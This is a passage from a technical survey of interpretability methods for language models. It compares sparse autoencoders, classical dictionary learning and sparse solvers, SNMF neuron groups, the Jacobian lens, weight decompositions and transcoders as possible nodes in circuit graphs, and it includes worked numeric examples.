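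A classical method that alternates FISTA with dictionary updates learned better dictionaries than SAEs when there were few features. With up to 500 features, it reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With 100 features, it recovered them almost perfectly from 1,000 training samples, while SAEs did worse however much data they had. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes. With 5,000 features, the learned columns had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the codes were about as poor as those of the SAEs.

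These results fit those of O'Neill and colleagues, in that a solver helps much only when the dictionary is right. Wrong dictionaries seem more common in language models, since the search that Engels and colleagues ran in place of the encoder removed little of the error in Gemma SAEs. Smith did find that a solver clearly improved the loss recovered at a given sparsity. In the same comparison, a dictionary from an SAE trained with about 100 active features gave better reconstructions than one trained for 20, even when the solver could use only 20.

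A likely reason is that an overly strict sparsity target damages the dictionary during training. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE whose L0 was too low mixed correlated features, even when the true feature directions were perpendicular. An analyst who wants a small graph might therefore do better to train a denser dictionary and use a solver to select fewer features from it.

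Codes from classical dictionary learning also work on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets, using a dictionary of 16,384 columns for Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with these codes, 94.6 per cent with TopK SAE codes and 95.6 per cent with the raw activations. On Pythia-70M the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. On Gemma, the dictionary learning codes consistently outperformed the SAE codes across datasets, but this doesn't establish that single features matched concepts better, because the classifiers could use the whole code at once. The datasets also contained no withheld combinations, the case in which the methods had differed most in simulations.

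Evidence on interpretability is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on layer 9 of GPT-2 small and ran a detection test on 500 features from each. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding with an iterative solver, and 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer. More accurate one-pass encoding may therefore help more than a solver, though O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned the solver well.

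K-SVD dictionaries scored much like SAEs on six SAEBench evaluations. Except on automated interpretability, they beat the ReLU SAE on nearly every measure on Gemma 2 2B and were competitive with newer SAE types. Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible result. The similar scores only weakly support this, because Chanin found so much noise in SAEBench. The K-SVD dictionaries contained pairs of almost identical columns, which Valentin and colleagues suspect made the features harder to explain. Training the columns in nested groups, as a Matryoshka SAE does, reduced the duplication and improved interpretability.

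*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) skips most of the learning by building a dictionary from sampled activation vectors. It uses about a million tokens instead of hundreds of millions, and takes minutes where an SAE for GPT-2 takes hours. This made dictionaries feasible for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, prediction loss in Pythia models rose about as much as with SAEs, or slightly more. In Gemma 2, it rose much more than with SAEs.

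### Matching pursuit as an encoder

An SAE can also be trained with a solver inside it, so that the dictionary adapts to the solver. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. They expected this to suit hierarchies of concepts, because subtracting a general feature such as "dog" leaves the part specific to the breed.

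The main test had 20 known concepts: 11 general ones, three of which each had three more specific concepts under them. The ReLU and TopK-type SAEs merged specific features with their general ones (feature absorption). A Matryoshka SAE avoided this but distorted the relations between concepts at the same level. The matching pursuit SAE recovered the relations both between levels and within a level, unless concepts at the same level overlapped strongly. It also reconstructed the activations of four vision models better than the other SAEs at the same sparsity.

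A larger test gave a much less favourable result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026, *SynthSAEBench*) generated data from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies and correlations, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 columns. Matching pursuit again gave the best reconstruction, but its features matched the true ones poorly. When the same number of dimensions was reduced so that the true features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained even more of the variance, but its features matched the true ones even less well. Each step of the algorithm can use any column that overlaps with the part of the input not yet reconstructed, whether or not that column's feature is present.

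Both tests contained hierarchies, so the difference probably comes from scale or from the larger dictionary having room for only a quarter of the features. Dictionaries for language models also have room for only some of the features, so the larger test is the better guide to them. Costa and colleagues present their SAE as a tool for studying one kind of structure, not as a generally better design.

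### From solver codes to nodes

None of these studies draws a circuit graph from solver codes. The online post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* comes closest. It mentions applying gradient pursuit to simple in-context learning tasks and, separately, applying the circuit method of Marks and colleagues to the same tasks. The construction below is derived from the mathematics of the Lasso, and no experiment has tested it.

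As with an SAE, the write vectors are the columns of $D$, and whatever the code doesn't reconstruct becomes an error node. Scoring nodes by their effect on the output also works the same way, since it needs only the activations and write vectors. Computing edges into a feature also requires a read vector, and a solver does not have a fixed one.

It does have one for each set of active features. Let $S$ be the active set, $D_S$ the matrix of active columns, and $s$ the vector of signs of their activations. At the Lasso's solution, the pull of the reconstruction error on each active feature exactly balances the penalty:

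$$D_S^{\top}(h - D_S z_S) = \lambda s.$$

If the active columns are linearly independent, solving for the code gives

$$z_S = (D_S^{\top}D_S)^{-1}(D_S^{\top}h - \lambda s) = D_S^{+}h - \lambda\,(D_S^{\top}D_S)^{-1}s,$$

where $D_S^{+} = (D_S^{\top}D_S)^{-1}D_S^{\top}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $D_S$. As long as the active set and the signs stay the same, the code is a linear function of $h$ plus a constant. The read vector $r_i$ of feature $i$ is its row of $D_S^{+}$, and the usual formula for a direct edge applies. Orthogonal matching pursuit has the same read vectors without the constant. For $S = \{1, 2\}$ in the example, they are $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$.

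These read vectors keep active features from interfering with each other, because $r_i^{\top}d_j$ is zero for any two different active features. Suppose an earlier feature contributes $(0.3, 0.4)$, which equals $0.5\,d_2$. The edges are then 0 into feature 1 and 0.5 into feature 2. If the dictionary columns were the read vectors, the edge into feature 1 would be 0.3, only because $d_1$ and $d_2$ overlap. A trained encoder would fall somewhere between these two choices of read vector, depending on how well its fixed correction suits the features active at that position.

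The price is that the read vectors change with the active set. When a feature $j$ joins $S$, let $v = d_j - D_SD_S^{+}d_j$ be the part of its column that the existing active columns cannot reproduce. The new read vectors are

$$r_j = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert_2^2}, \qquad r_i^{\text{new}} = r_i - (r_i^{\top}d_j)\,r_j \quad \text{for } i \in S.$$

Each existing read vector $r_i$ therefore changes unless $r_i^{\top}d_j$ is exactly zero. When only feature 1 is active, its read vector is $(1, 0)$, so the contribution $(0.3, 0.4)$ gives an edge of 0.3 into feature 1. When feature 2 is also active, feature 1's read vector becomes $(1, -0.75)$ and the edge drops to zero, although neither the earlier feature nor the model's weights have changed.

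For this reason, an edge weight from one prompt would not carry over to another, even along a path that stays in the residual stream and has the same Jacobian on both. A graph averaged over prompts would mix edges measured with different read vectors. The effects of interventions would also be harder to predict. In the TopK SAEs that Li studied, a standard graph missed features that switched on, but the read vectors of the others stayed valid. With solver codes, when one feature switches on or off, the edges into all the others change. The Lasso reduces this problem because, when its solution is unique, a feature enters the code at zero and grows smoothly, whereas the two pursuit algorithms can jump from one feature to another. An analyst could also predict the change in $h$ and rerun the solver, much as Li's margin graph reapplies the TopK rule.

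Near-duplicate columns would make the edges unstable. If two active columns have a cosine similarity of 0.99, their read vectors are about seven times as long as the columns and point in almost opposite directions from each other. A small change in $h$ would produce large edges of opposite sign into two features that mean nearly the same thing. The K-SVD dictionaries contain such pairs, though a solver may rarely activate both at once. Costa and colleagues found that features in their matching pursuit dictionaries overlapped more than features in ordinary SAEs, but that the features active together overlapped less.

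Solver codes can share a graph with SAE features, since both kinds of node have an activation, a read vector and a write vector on any given prompt. The easiest way to try this would be to keep an existing SAE's dictionary, replace its encoder with a solver at some layers, and compare the resulting graph with the original. The results of Engels and colleagues suggest that the error nodes would probably shrink only a little. The graphs would differ mostly in their weak nodes, because Smith found that solver and encoder activations agreed closely for strongly active features but hardly at all for weak ones. Smith also considers it implausible that a network runs an iterative search to read its features, so the weak features that only a solver finds may play no part in the model's computation. Ablating them and measuring the effect on later layers would test this directly.

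## Can a dictionary come from factorising activations, Jacobians or weights?

K-SVD factorises a matrix of activations into a dictionary and a set of sparse codes. Other methods use different constraints or factorise other matrices. Some group neurons that fire together, some find directions that later layers respond to, and some divide the weights into parts. All of them yield candidate nodes, but most experiments test these candidates one at a time instead of joining them into circuit graphs.

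### Groups of neurons that fire together

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) to the hidden neurons of MLPs. They ran a model on a large text and stored the neuron activations in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. SNMF approximates this matrix as

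$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, with one weight per neuron, and the matching row of $Y$ gives the feature's activation on every token. The weights can be negative because neuron activations often are. The entries of $Y$ must be nonnegative, so a feature either adds its pattern of neurons to the reconstruction or contributes nothing.

The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between two updates:

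$$Z \leftarrow AY^{\top}(YY^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^{\top}A]^{+} + [Z^{\top}Z]^{-}Y}{[Z^{\top}A]^{-} + [Z^{\top}Z]^{+}Y}} .$$

Here $[M]^{+}$ keeps the positive entries of $M$, $[M]^{-}$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and the division and root act on each entry separately. The update of $Z$ is an ordinary least-squares fit. The update of $Y$ only multiplies by nonnegative numbers, so no feature activation can become negative. Suppose a single feature has weights $(2, -1)$ on two neurons, and the neurons' activations on a token are $(4, -2)$. The correct feature activation is 2. Starting from 1, the update gives 1.41, then 1.68, and approaches 2. On a token with neuron activations of $(-4, 2)$, the numerator is zero, so the feature activation becomes zero after one update.

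Shafran and colleagues also keep only a fixed percentage of the entries in each column of $Z$, the largest ones, so every feature is a small group of neurons. Unlike an SAE, SNMF doesn't limit how many features are active on a token, so a graph of SNMF features could have many active nodes at each position, even though each node is simple to describe.

A group becomes a node through the down projection. If $z_i$ is its column of $Z$, its write vector is

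$$f_i = W_{\text{down}}\,z_i .$$

Suppose a group combines two neurons, one with weight 0.5 that writes along $(1, 0)$ and one with weight 1 that writes along $(1, 1)$. The group's write vector is $(1.5, 1)$, and with an activation of 2 it adds $(3, 2)$ to the residual stream. To find the activation on a new prompt, an analyst can keep $Z$ fixed and solve for nonnegative coefficients, which is again a linear inverse problem. Edges into the group pass through the nonlinearity of every neuron in it, so computing them requires RelP or another approximation. The error node would probably be large, because reconstructions from 100 features can vary in at most 100 directions, while each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons.

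Shafran and colleagues tested whether features match concepts and can steer a model, but did not test them as nodes. They used 100 to 400 features per layer in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For concept detection, a language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most. The test then compared the feature's response to five new sentences that fitted the description with its response to five neutral ones. Over three quarters of the SNMF features responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. SNMF features scored similarly to or better than public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same data. As in other detection tests with unrelated controls, an overly broad description would lower the score very little.

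The steering results favour SNMF more clearly. Shafran and colleagues amplified one feature at a time while the model continued the words "I think that", and a language model rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. SNMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference in means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. SNMF beat even the SAEs of equal size, so dictionary size cannot fully explain its advantage. Size may explain part of its lead over the public SAEs, which have far more features, because a random sample of those features may contain narrower concepts that are harder to steer towards.

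The groups also overlap. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. A graph could therefore represent "Thursday" with one node for the shared neurons and another for the exclusive ones. This would keep the general concept visible where an SAE might absorb it. Nobody knows yet whether this works with the thousands of features in a typical dictionary, since Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500.

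### Directions that the next layer uses

SNMF groups neurons by what fires together, without regard to what later layers do with the result. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start from the later layers instead. Their method, LIB, works backwards from the end of the network and chooses new axes for each layer in three steps:

1. Rotate the activations onto their principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
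2. For every sample $x$, compute the Jacobian $J(x)$ of the next layer's features with respect to these coordinates. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors, which are also the eigenvectors of $\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)$.
3. Rotate the activations onto these vectors, drop those with singular values near zero, and multiply the rest by their singular values.

In the earlier example, the activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer uses only the second. Principal component analysis ranks the unused coordinate first, but LIB drops it because the next layer's derivative with respect to it is zero.

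Bushnaq and colleagues then drew a graph of the whole network. For each edge, they used integrated gradients to measure the effect of one feature on another in the next layer, and took the root mean square over the dataset. On a transformer trained to do modular addition and an MLP trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, LIB found features that mattered more to the computation than principal components did. On CIFAR-10, the features also interacted more sparsely. LIB didn't help substantially on GPT-2 small or a smaller language model trained on children's stories. The interactions were sparser than with principal components in some cases but still dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

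Bushnaq and colleagues deliberately assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own axis, so the superposition hypothesis predicts this failure. The failure is not strong evidence for the hypothesis, though, because the method may instead have failed because it chose poor axes. Bushnaq and colleagues did not prove that their axes give the sparsest interactions over a whole dataset.

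Farnik et al. (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the aim of sparse interactions but allow more features than dimensions. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and add a penalty on the derivatives between the two sets of features:

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \left|\frac{\partial z^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial z^{\text{in}}_j}\right| .$$

The direct edge between two active features is this derivative multiplied by the input feature's activation, so the training penalises the edges of the circuit graph that will be built later. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features have 268 million pairs, so computing every derivative would be impractical. But if only 32 features are active on each side, at most 1,024 of the derivatives are nonzero.

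The resulting computations were considerably sparser, and the language models performed about as well with these reconstructions as with those of ordinary SAEs. Farnik et al. also found sparser computations in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the penalty brings out structure the model has learned rather than simply imposing it. But a derivative describes only small changes. Switching a feature off may have a large effect even if the slope at its current activation is almost zero, so a sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee that the missing edges are unimportant.

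### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, looks past the next layer to the model's output, and it gives every token in the vocabulary a direction of its own. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each and computed how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final residual stream at that position and all later ones. They then averaged over positions and sequences:

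$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\,p,\; t,\; s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_L(s)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^{\top}u_w ,$$

where $p$ runs over the sequences, $h_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $L$ is the final layer, and $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. The lens vector $v_w$ is the direction that, on average, disposes the model to produce $w$ now or later. The final normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes in the direction. The calculation needs one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream on each prompt, but only once per model.

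Averaging removes effects that depend on context. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens drops it. LIB would keep the same direction because it sums squared derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues chose the plain average to find what the model is generally ready to output, rather than how it uses a concept in one prompt.

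Averaging also leaves a Jacobian that amplifies some directions much more than others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) expresses each lens vector as a weighted sum of the averaged Jacobian's right singular vectors. The weights depend on the singular values and on how well each singular vector's effect aligns with the token's unembedding vector. Unrelated tokens can therefore have similar lens vectors. For example, suppose $J_\ell$ stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, and two tokens have the perpendicular unembedding vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Their lens vectors are $(1.8, 0.8)$ and $(2.4, -0.6)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.79.

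To read an activation, an analyst multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the model's normalisation and unembedding, and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. To get a short list of an activation's contents instead, Gurnee and colleagues used gradient pursuit to approximate it as a nonnegative combination of usually no more than 25 lens vectors. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space.

To change an activation, they can add a lens vector, remove it, or swap two concepts. For a swap, they place the two lens vectors in a matrix $V$, compute the coordinates $c = V^{+}h$ with the pseudo-inverse, exchange the two entries, and write the result back:

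$$h' = h + V\big(\operatorname{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

If the lens vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation is $(1.3, 0.4, 2)$, the coordinates are $(1, 0.5)$. Swapping the two coordinates changes the activation to $(1.1, 0.8, 2)$. The third number stays the same because both lens vectors are zero in that position.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test whether the swap works only because the "spider" vector contains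 some of the "8" vector, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

### From the J-lens to the J++ lens

In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens mostly returns noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. *R-lens*, an online post, gives evidence that the lens fails. The R-lens takes the same average as the J-lens, but its backward pass uses RelP's rules for normalisation and gated MLPs, and ordinary gradients through attention. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared on the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and only at layer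 14 with the J-lens. The improvement grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) made a further change with the J++ lens, described in *Circuits Updates* in October. Some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that weights all positions equally. The J++ lens therefore groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The lens also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. It revealed the model's intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this result as preliminary. Despite the clusters, the final lens is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens in any of the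 procedures above.

The lenses may be less useful for small models. *J-Lens*, a post on LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the J-space depends on model size. Much circuit research uses models of about GPT-2's size, so a graph method based on the lens would need to be tested separately on models that small.

### Lens vectors as nodes

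In the studies of these lenses, researchers read and change individual directions but don't join them into an attribution graph. One contributor to the online discussion *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* classes the J-lens as a technique for finding a model's variables and expects it to reveal little about how the model computes them. Gurnee and colleagues leave open what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

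They did measure how strongly lens vectors connect to the rest of the network. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the write vectors of single neurons about as much as random directions. They also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in these layers that copy lens vectors most faithfully between positions. With those heads switched off, the model reported a concept planted in its activations 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. These are average properties of many connections, but an attribution graph needs the particular connections that matter on one prompt.

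A circuit graph with lens vectors as nodes would be straightforward to build in principle. The lens vectors form a known dictionary, gradient pursuit computes their activations, and the active set determines the read vectors, as with any solver code. But most of each model activation would go into error nodes, because lens vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the variance of the model's activations beyond what random directions explained.

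A graph of lens vectors might still explain much of some behaviours, such as answering two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues took 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step and represented that step by an average activation computed without the lens. The J-space component of this activation contained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent of cases, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space later in the model.

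A dictionary built from the lens would miss much of what the model does automatically. When Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French", it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although the number appeared when they asked for the character count. In a graph of either continuing the passage or breaking lines, error nodes would probably carry most of the influence.

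The lens also has no vector for a concept that lacks a single-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list of active words doesn't show how they relate either, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could be three independent ideas or parts of one thought.

Lens vectors may not match the directions in which the model writes concepts. A lens vector is a gradient, so it describes which changes to an activation raise a token's score. This makes it a natural read vector, but decomposing an activation into lens vectors also treats them as write vectors. If a token's average score is $h_1 + h_2$, its lens vector is $(1, 1)$, but earlier layers might write the concept along $(1, 0)$. The successful swaps suggest that the two directions are often close enough to be useful, but mismatches may account for part of the unexplained variance.

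SAE features could fill many of these gaps. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small share of SAE features align with the J-space, and that the others mostly represent syntax and other low-level properties. In the early part of the middle layers, the MLPs amplified the best-aligned SAE features even more than they amplified the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that those features are closer to the directions the model uses. An analyst might therefore do best to keep SAE features as the nodes and use the lens to label the ones the model can put into words.

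### Parts of the weights

An activation feature describes something the model represents on an input. A weight component is part of what the model does to the input. Suppose a weight matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} .$$

On an input $x$, component $c$ contributes $(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c$, so like a feature it has a read vector $v_c$, an activation $v_c^{\top}x$ and a write vector $u_c$. But the components must sum to the model's weights, whereas a feature dictionary only has to fit the activations in its training data. If the sum is exact, the matrix needs no error node. Components might also help locate where a model stores a fact. Ideally, one component would hold the link between Texas and Austin and be inactive on a question about France.

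A matrix can be divided into components in infinitely many ways, so a method needs a criterion for a good division. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced in 2025, divides all of a network's parameters at once, and a component can span several layers. Training favours simple components and divisions in which only a few components matter on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate which ones matter.

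Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey replaced this estimate later in 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition. It divides each weight matrix into parts of the form $u_c v_c^{\top}$ and trains a small network to predict each part's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies every part by a random factor

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0, 1),$$

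and penalises any change in the model's output. A further penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, one with 0.8 may shrink by up to a fifth, and one with 0 may shrink to nothing. Low importance therefore means that the output should survive the part's removal, even when other unimportant parts shrink at the same time. A part can have a large activation $v_c^{\top}x$ and still be unimportant, for example because later layers ignore what it writes.

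The importances offer a principled way to choose a graph's nodes, and the direct-edge formula then applies with $v_c$ and $u_c$ as the read and write vectors. Parts of the matrices that compute attention queries and keys are an exception. These parts change where a head attends, so a graph with frozen attention would leave them out.

The original experiments with both methods used toy models with known mechanisms. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the stochastic method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. In GPT-2 small, they located parts for concepts such as golf and basketball, which is evidence about individual nodes but not about the edges between them.

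The Mixture of Decoders, which James Oldfield and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses weights as units, but it learns new ones. It replaces an MLP with thousands of linear maps, of which only a few are active on any token:

$$\hat y = \sum_n a_n W_n z, \qquad W_n = \operatorname{diag}(c_n)\,D .$$

Here $z$ is a hidden vector and the $a_n$ are sparse activations, both computed from the MLP's input. All the maps share the matrix $D$, so each additional map adds little more than the vector $c_n$. Because the maps are trained to approximate the MLP's output, a graph would still need an error node.

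A map also has no fixed write vector. If $c_n = (1, 2)$, it writes along $(1, 2)$ when $Dz = (1, 1)$ and along $(1, -2)$ when $Dz = (1, -1)$. On a single prompt, an analyst could record the vector it wrote. But the same map might be active on two prompts and write different vectors, so the analyst could not conclude from a shared node alone that the model had done the same thing on both.

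## What does a transcoder gain by modelling the MLP from input to output?

A transcoder replaces an MLP with features that each have one read vector and one write vector, both fixed across inputs. An analyst can therefore compute part of the edge between two such features before running any prompt. The Mixture of Decoders also replaces an MLP with learned parts, but those parts have no fixed write vectors.

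### The obstacle between two SAE features

Suppose an SAE feature for Polish surnames sits just before an MLP, and an experiment on one prompt shows that it activates an SAE feature just after the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this shows little about how the two features behave on other prompts. English surnames might also activate the later feature, and the Polish feature might sometimes fire without affecting the later feature.

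The surname feature's influence through a single neuron depends on the rest of the neuron's input. Suppose the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v + c)$, where $v$ is the surname feature's contribution and $c$ is the contribution of everything else. If $v = 2$ and $c = 1$, the ReLU's slope is 1, and multiplying it by $v$ gives an influence of 2. If $c = -5$ instead, the slope is 0, so the influence is also 0. An SAE feature usually acts through very many neurons, each with its own $c$.

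A transcoder avoids this by learning the step from the MLP's input $x$ to its output $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

An SAE on the MLP's output has the same decoder and the same loss, but its encoder reads the vector it has to rebuild:

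$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

| Dictionary | Vector it reads | Vector it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP's input | $x$ | $x$ |
| SAE on the MLP's output | $y$ | $y$ |
| Transcoder | $x$ | $y$ |

A transcoder is itself an MLP with a very wide hidden layer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that its nonlinearity is acceptable, while the original MLP's is an obstacle, because sparsity makes the transcoder's hidden units interpretable. Each unit can therefore be a node, which keeps the nonlinearity inside the nodes and allows the edges between them to be linear.

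### An edge in two factors

Let $t$ be an active transcoder feature in a later layer, with read vector $r_t$. Apart from a constant, its activation is the dot product of $r_t$ with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum, so an earlier MLP contributes $r_t^{\top}\mathrm{MLP}(x)$. Replacing that MLP with its transcoder gives

$$r_t^{\top}\,\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx r_t^{\top}\Big(\sum_s a_s w_s + b_{\text{dec}}\Big) = \sum_s a_s\,(r_t^{\top} w_s) + \text{constant},$$

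and each term of the sum is one edge:

$$A_{s\to t} = \underbrace{a_s}_{\text{depends on the input}}\;\underbrace{r_t^{\top} w_s}_{\text{fixed}} .$$

This is the direct-edge formula with the identity matrix as $J$, so it covers only the path that stays in the residual stream at one position. A path through an attention head also has a fixed part, the head's matrix, but the attention weight and the normalisation divisors depend on the prompt.

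Suppose $w_s = (0.5, 1)$ and $r_t = (2, 1)$, so the fixed part $w_s \cdot r_t$ is 2. The edge is 6 on a prompt where $a_s = 3$, and 1 on a second prompt where $a_s = 0.5$. If the target has an offset of −2 and no other input, its activation is 4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. If another feature contributes −5 on the first prompt, the target is inactive there too, although the edge from $s$ is still 6. The fixed part gives the effect of each unit of source activation on the target's preactivation, but it doesn't determine whether the target activates.

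### Reading weights without a prompt

The fixed part can also be computed for tokens. Taking the dot product of a feature's read vector with each token's embedding ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by their direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", all endings of Eastern European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much such information reveals by trying to interpret random features in the ninth layer without reading any of the text that activated them. They could use activations and graphs, but had to infer the words from the weights. One feature's connections pointed to an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, and examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" confirmed this. They wrongly guessed that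 another feature fires on phrases about estimated quantities.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automated the idea. The method keeps only the connections that are much stronger than the rest, collects the tokens they point to, and runs the model to check that those tokens activate the feature. It produced a validated description for 58.8 per cent of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context, which a list of tokens cannot capture.

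A large fixed weight may also never be used. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so almost every pair of features has some overlap between write and read vectors, even if the two never occur in the same text. *Circuit Tracing* calls this interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest fixed weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each fixed weight by the source's average activation, weighted by the target's:

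$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; r_t^{\top} w_s .$$

A fixed weight of 5 between features that never fire together now scores 0, while a weight of 0.5 scores 2 if the weighted average is 4. Many more of the top connections made sense after this correction. But it can rank tiny weights highly just because two features often fire together, and it hides inhibition. If a source always switches the target off, the two are never active at once, so an important weight also scores 0.

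### The first tests

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs at one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Each dictionary had 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions. They replaced the MLP's output with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured the model's prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens. At the same L0, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. However, they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

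In a blind comparison, 50 transcoder features were rated alongside 50 features from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input, with similar sparsity and loss. Of these, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features were judged interpretable, which is no real difference in samples this small. Among the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

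The main circuit test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. Earlier research had traced much of this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 versions of the prompt, from 1700 to 1799, and ranked the layer's transcoder features and neurons by how much their activations varied across them. They then kept only the top few features or the top few neurons and set the rest to zero. The score was the total probability of later years minus that of the same or earlier years.

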